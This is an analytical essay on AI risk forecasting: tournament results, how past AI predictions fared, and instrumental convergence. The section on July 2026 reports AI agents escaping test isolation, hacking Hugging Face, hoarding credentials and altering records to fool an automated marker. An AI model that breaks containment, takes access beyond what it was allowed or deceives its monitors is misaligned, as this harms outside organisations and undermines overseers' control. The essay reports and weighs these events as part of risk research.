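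Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams. They could win money for accurate forecasts about the next few years. The answers to more distant questions, such as those about 2100, would come too late for prizes, so the organisers instead rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they also designed the incentives to encourage explanations that improved other people's forecasts, which gave participants a reason to share good arguments.

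The table gives median forecasts for 2100. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the first two rows specialize in AI.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
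| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed these differences.

About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more worried, as critics of the movement would predict. But going to a meetup is a loose measure of belonging, and the two groups differed in many other ways, such as the experts' choice to spend their careers on disasters.

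Specialists in nuclear risk put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure of 0.074%. For AI, the specialists' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. If the culture of EA were the main reason for the gap on AI, we would expect a much smaller gap on nuclear war, which has worried people since 1945. It seems more likely that people who study a danger for a living tend to think it is large, or that people who think it is large tend to study it. However, the nuclear specialists were not a random sample of their field, and some may also have had ties to EA, which would weaken this argument.

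Karger and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning rather than honest disagreement. They write that the lack of movement in participants' views would be puzzling if they were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when no result could embarrass them. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

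This is the best evidence of bias from any of the institute's studies, but an honest person could have behaved the same way. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 has no reason to make extreme forecasts for 2024. And someone whose colleagues are all worried will probably overestimate how worried strangers are, even without wanting to believe it. The pattern would be stronger evidence of bias if the believers' forecasts had become extreme just after the last date the organisers could check them, whatever that date was.

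### The roots of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, narrower follow-up to find out what drives disagreement about AI risk in particular. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The organisers found the concerned group, all of them experts, through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider EA community. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

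Participants read each other's arguments, wrote replies and talked on video calls. Before and after, they estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The small changes were in the right direction, but many participants did not attribute them to the other side's arguments. The organisers also found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or had not tried.

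They then asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. According to the institute's replication files, *adversarial-collab*, participants forecast how worried they would be after each possible answer to each crux.

It is harder than it sounds to find a question that should bring two people closer together, because they have to disagree about what the answer will be. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, so they are 19 points apart. The concerned person thinks there is a 60% chance that a certain question will get the answer "yes", which would raise her estimate to 30%, while "no" would lower it to 5%. The sceptic thinks "yes" has only a 20% chance. It would raise his estimate to 5%, and "no" would lower it to zero. "Yes" would leave them 25 points apart, and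 "no" would leave them 5 points apart. A neutral observer who gave "yes" a 40% chance would expect the gap to shrink to 13 points. But if all three gave "yes" the same chance, the expected gap would stay at 19 points, because each person's possible future estimates have to average out to the present one.

The participants found no near-term question that did this well. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the top questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

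Most of the disagreement came from people's general outlook and what they expected after 2030. The sceptics gave more weight to how rarely anything like extinction happens and expected change to be slow enough for people to respond, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about what very capable machines would do.

The groups were much closer when they looked further ahead. Asked about the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. People determined to think well of AI would be unlikely to say 30%. But a forecast for the year 3000 has no consequences for the people making it,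 so it is also where they can most easily concede a risk.

*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper, reaches a similar view of where the dispute lies by studying a different group, guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It sorts their arguments into claims about definitions, facts, causes and morals. It traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to beliefs about causes, particularly about whether people can design a complex system to behave as they intend or whether it will develop behaviour that nobody designed. That is close to premise 3 of the risk argument. Podcast guests are an odd sample, but if they are representative in this respect, the two sides do not differ mainly in their values. One would expect them to if longtermism were responsible for the dispute.

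### Were the worried forecasters worse forecasters?

If one side reasoned badly in general, its members should have made worse predictions about things that have since happened. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes on 38 of the tournament's questions that had an answer by mid-2025. It found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and that there was no meaningful relationship between people's accuracy and how worried they were about AI in the long run.

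This makes it hard to dismiss the concerned participants as unable to judge evidence, or the sceptics as people who don't follow the subject. It has less bearing on Karger and colleagues' suspicion that people let their wishes shape their forecasts when nobody can check the result. Someone who does that would forecast the near future carefully but could still be badly biased about 2100.

The institute's studies show that unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments did not cause the participants' disagreement, and that differing expectations about the next few years explain little of it. These findings come from volunteers, though, and the 22 people in the smaller study took part because they already disagreed strongly. People with less settled opinions might have changed their minds more. Both studies also ended by mid-2023, before AI agents could do much. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*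 (Rosenberg 2025), the *Risk Analysis* paper on the smaller study, describes it as an exploration of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

Neither study can show whether bias produced the gap in the first place, but even a small bias could have. Suppose someone reads a series of reports that contain no real information, and thinks each one 54.5% likely to be true if she likes it and 45.5% if she doesn't, a difference of 9 points, as in Thaler's experiment. Every report then pushes her in the same direction and multiplies her odds by about 1.2, because she slightly believes the ones she likes and slightly disbelieves the others. After 30 reports she would have gone from the sceptics' 0.12% to about 21%, roughly where the concerned group ended. Real reports contain information that would usually pull her back towards the truth, but there is much less of it about the year 2100 than about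 last year's murder rate.

### What would count as evidence

Behavior reveals bias only if an honest person would be unlikely to behave that way, whatever they believed at the start. Thaler's experiment meets this condition. So does asking people in advance how much each possible result would change their views, then checking whether their views change as they predicted. Someone who thinks a test is unreliable can say so beforehand, but if they object to its flaws only after it goes against them, their starting beliefs do little to explain the objection. The institute's participants made conditional forecasts of this kind in 2023, so by 2030 researchers could ask them again, allowing for whatever else they have learned.

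Another test is whether people's opinions change when their stake in the issue does. It works best when the stake changes for reasons unrelated to their opinions, for example when an AI safety researcher moves to another field because her partner found a job abroad. Including people who left because they had stopped believing in the danger would make the field look biased even if it was not.

| Test | Bias in people who warn | Bias in people who dismiss the warnings | Sound reasoning in either camp |
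|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler's experiment with questions about AI | They trust "more dangerous than you guessed" more | They trust "less dangerous than you guessed" more | They trust both messages equally |
| Promises made before a result | They lower their estimate less than they said they would after good news | They raise their estimate less than they said they would after bad news | They move about as far as they said they would |
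| A change in personal stake | They worry less after leaving a safety job for unrelated reasons | They worry more after selling AI shares for unrelated reasons | Their estimate stays about the same |
| Estimates over several years | They almost never become less worried, whatever happens | They almost never become more worried, whatever happens | They move in both directions as the news changes |

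## Whose predictions have held up?

If people fear AI only to please their friends or donors, their forecasts should be poor, because friends and donors don't know how fast AI will improve. The same goes for people who dismiss the danger to protect a reputation or an investment. Anyone can check forecasts that were made in advance and stated clearly enough to be proved wrong, but many of the best-known claims on both sides don't meet those conditions.

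### AI 2027 so far

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which a company automates programming, then AI research, and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. A story this detailed was bound to be wrong somewhere, so it is fairer to ask whether AI is progressing at the speed it predicted.

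*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that pace, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. The table gives some details.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
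| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions, but they did not choose the most flattering total. Averaging the scores for individual predictions would have given 75%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would have counted too heavily in the average. They were more generous about the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress slightly exceeded the pace of a corrected forecast but was only 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error but is the one a strict grader would use.

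In the summer of 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. The increase does not show that AI had sped up, because the new calculation left out some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports errors in the team's predictions about society. The team's largest miss was on public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it. In the story, China also merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this.

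Kokotajlo and his colleagues pushed their forecasts back during 2025 and then brought them forward, revising in both directions as people who follow the evidence should. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the summer, three methods for calculating that date gave him nearly the same answer, which made him more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views in choosing them.

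Kokotajlo had an earlier success with a 2021 blog post describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "he got it all right", then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, sooner than he expected. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not materialise. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he is a friendly judge.

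### What 421 worried forecasters expected

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected predictions from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025, a better sample than one talented forecaster. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions for 2025 with what happened.

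| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
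| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These people expected rapid progress, and overall they did not overestimate it. They overestimated AI's performance on one of the four tests, underestimated it on two, and predicted only about half the revenue that the companies reached. They also overestimated how much the public would worry. Those who expected AI to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the results do not favour the shortest timelines.

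The survey included too few unworried people to show whether worried people forecast better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which included both groups, worry about the long run had no meaningful relationship with accuracy.

Epoch AI also counts one case in which forecasters underestimated danger. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, but OpenAI did raise it. A model could qualify for the higher rating by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field.

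A company's rating does not measure what people can do with its models, however. A randomised trial published in February 2026 found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help in a biology laboratory. That counts against anyone who said 2025 chatbots had already made laboratory novices dangerous. It is weaker evidence about people with some training or about later models, and the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

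### Deadlines that passed

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the 20th century. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people. Both were wrong about the date.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) scored 12 predictions about that year, and nine expected too much too soon. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, feared that AI would become able to cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths that year, and Taylor thinks he was probably wrong.

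People notice bold predictions more than cautious ones, so the list overstates how often forecasters expect too much. Musk and Amodei also sell AI, so they have a reason to promise fast progress whether or not they fear it. But the failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a confident date for AGI, especially one a year or two away.

Some people who warn about AI have underestimated its progress, an error that a wish to frighten people would not explain. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast the arrival of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy in 2020, assumed that algorithms were becoming about 30% more efficient each year. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a later analysis that puts the true rate at 200%. The error made her forecast too slow. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reports that her January prediction of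 the length of software tasks AI could handle already looked too low by early March.

### What the sceptics predicted

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made the only prediction on Taylor's list that she scored as simply correct. Marcus and Brundage disagreed about AI's prospects on a list of tasks, and Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. His prediction gave a date and a number, and it could easily have been wrong.

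Sceptics have done worse when they took a current failure as a sign of a lasting limit. Alexander cites the sum about trophies, which GPT-4 soon managed, and Steven Pinker's remark in 2023 that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Pinker added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Later models handle such questions easily, but we can't score his doubt about exponential improvement without choosing a measure. The length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially, whereas a test score cannot grow that way for long because it stops at 100%. Alexander was choosing examples to use against an opponent, so they may not represent Pinker's whole record.

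Yann LeCun made a similar mistake on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that a model trained only on text, even a distant successor he called "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models were correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun's broader claim, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, could still be right, but he gave no date by which to judge it.

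Experts with no fixed position on either side have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert on its AI panel was substantially underestimating progress. The panel was not dismissive of AI, since Taylor records that it expected the share of working hours assisted by AI to rise from 2% to 18% by 2030.

Expert opinion has also moved towards the people who expected AGI early. A scorecard on the EA Forum, *Situational Awareness*, reports that experts' median forecast for AGI moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. That is a large shift, but AGI has not arrived and the experts may have overcorrected.

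### An old theory and the events of July 2026

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) set out an early version of instrumental convergence, the reasoning behind premise 4. A system whose goal is to win at chess will win more often if it improves itself and gets more computing power, and it won't win if someone changes its goal to losing. Omohundro therefore expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, gather resources and protect their goals.

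Responsible Intelligent Systems, a Utrecht University blog, dismissed Omohundro's idea in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018). Neither side's position was easy to disprove. Omohundro gave no date, and he said that the drives would appear "unless explicitly counteracted". If a system behaved well, a defender could say that it was not advanced enough or that its makers had counteracted the drives.

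The theory got its most public test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains. Cotra, one of the three, had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to get the answers. They believed that an automated marker would also check their method, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them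 fool it. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

Some observers thought the incident showed only faulty testing. In July, ndurner wrote in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* that OpenAI had set the goal, supplied the tools, switched off safeguards and left a route to the internet open. On this view, the agents were reward hacking, or finding an unintended way to score well. The essay cites the researcher Herbie Bradley, who argued that reward hacking does not imply the more dangerous behaviour Omohundro predicted. Ann Dooms, a mathematician at VUB in Brussels, also blames "serious technical blunders" and thinks people overlook them because they talk about the agents as if they were human.

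There is good evidence of carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The "faulty testing" explanation fits some incidents at Anthropic even better. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access during exercises, and they entered outside organisations' systems assuming that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

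However, poor security at OpenAI explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried to. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models' capability. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. It found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun to collect access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. This resembles the drive to gather resources that Omohundro described, and the July essay could not have taken it into account.

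Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* adds, against the narrower reading, that an AI that turns the world into paperclips is also "only doing what it was told". So even if the agents were pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them, that does not distinguish the incident from what the theory predicts.

However, the incident supports only part of the theory. Under premise 4, a system will resist correction as well as gather resources. ndurner points out that the agents did not fight when people contained them. They looked for ways to alter records of their own actions, but their aim was to deceive the automated marker, and Cotra writes that they "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky". Some also risked failing their own tasks to help other agents, which a system that cared only about its own score would not do. Cotra knew the theory well but had expected neither this cooperation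 nor the scale of the attack.

OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed with one another during the attack, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. If rewards for cheating and the lack of an acceptable way to stop produced the agents' behaviour, engineers may be able to train it away. Omohundro's claim about systems of any design would then look too strong, although he allowed for countermeasures.

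The published evidence cannot settle this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR has since called for fuller investigations into whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers could also give other companies' agents impossible tasks in a secure environment. If agents trained very differently also began to gather access and information, a flaw in OpenAI's training would be a much less likely explanation.

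### Why good forecasts of progress don't settle extinction

In a leader republished by Hindustan Times, *The Economist*, though critical of effective altruism, calls the movement's repeated success in predicting rapid AI progress "impressive". It adds that many recent incidents resemble frightening scenarios from old effective altruist blogs. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the policy institute IST, also treats the summer's incidents as expected.

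A scenario's resemblance to later events is weak evidence of foresight unless someone also counts the scenarios that did not happen. Suppose 1,000 bloggers each answer five yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. About 31 of them will get all five right, and readers will remember those 31. Effective altruists have published many scenarios, and nobody seems to have scored them all. Critics make a similar mistake when they collect only failed predictions of disaster.

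Even a perfect record of predicting AI's capabilities would mainly support premise 1, that companies will build AI able to outperform people. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, puts the conclusion at about 3%. If she becomes certain of premise 1, the conclusion rises only to about 6%. If she also raises premise 4 to 80% because of the events of July, it rises to 10%, a substantial increase that still does not make catastrophe likely.

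Forecasting extinction also differs from forecasting test scores. A forecaster can extrapolate from several years of scores and find out within months whether the prediction was right. The survey's respondents did worse on AI's effects in the world, and Epoch AI suggests this was partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Nobody has data on AI takeovers, and another year of survival is little evidence against someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10%. If that risk is spread evenly over the years, the chance of surviving any particular year is more than 99.8%.

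Forecasts about the steps on the way to a catastrophe are easier to check. Cotra wrote at the end of August 2026 that within six months AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That forecast has a date, but because it is about what agents could do, a laboratory would have to test them carefully to check it. On the other side, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027, and that "nothing particularly scary" would happen before then. The second prediction already looks doubtful because OpenAI has since called the July incident a "warning shot", though what counts as "scary" is arguably a matter of opinion.
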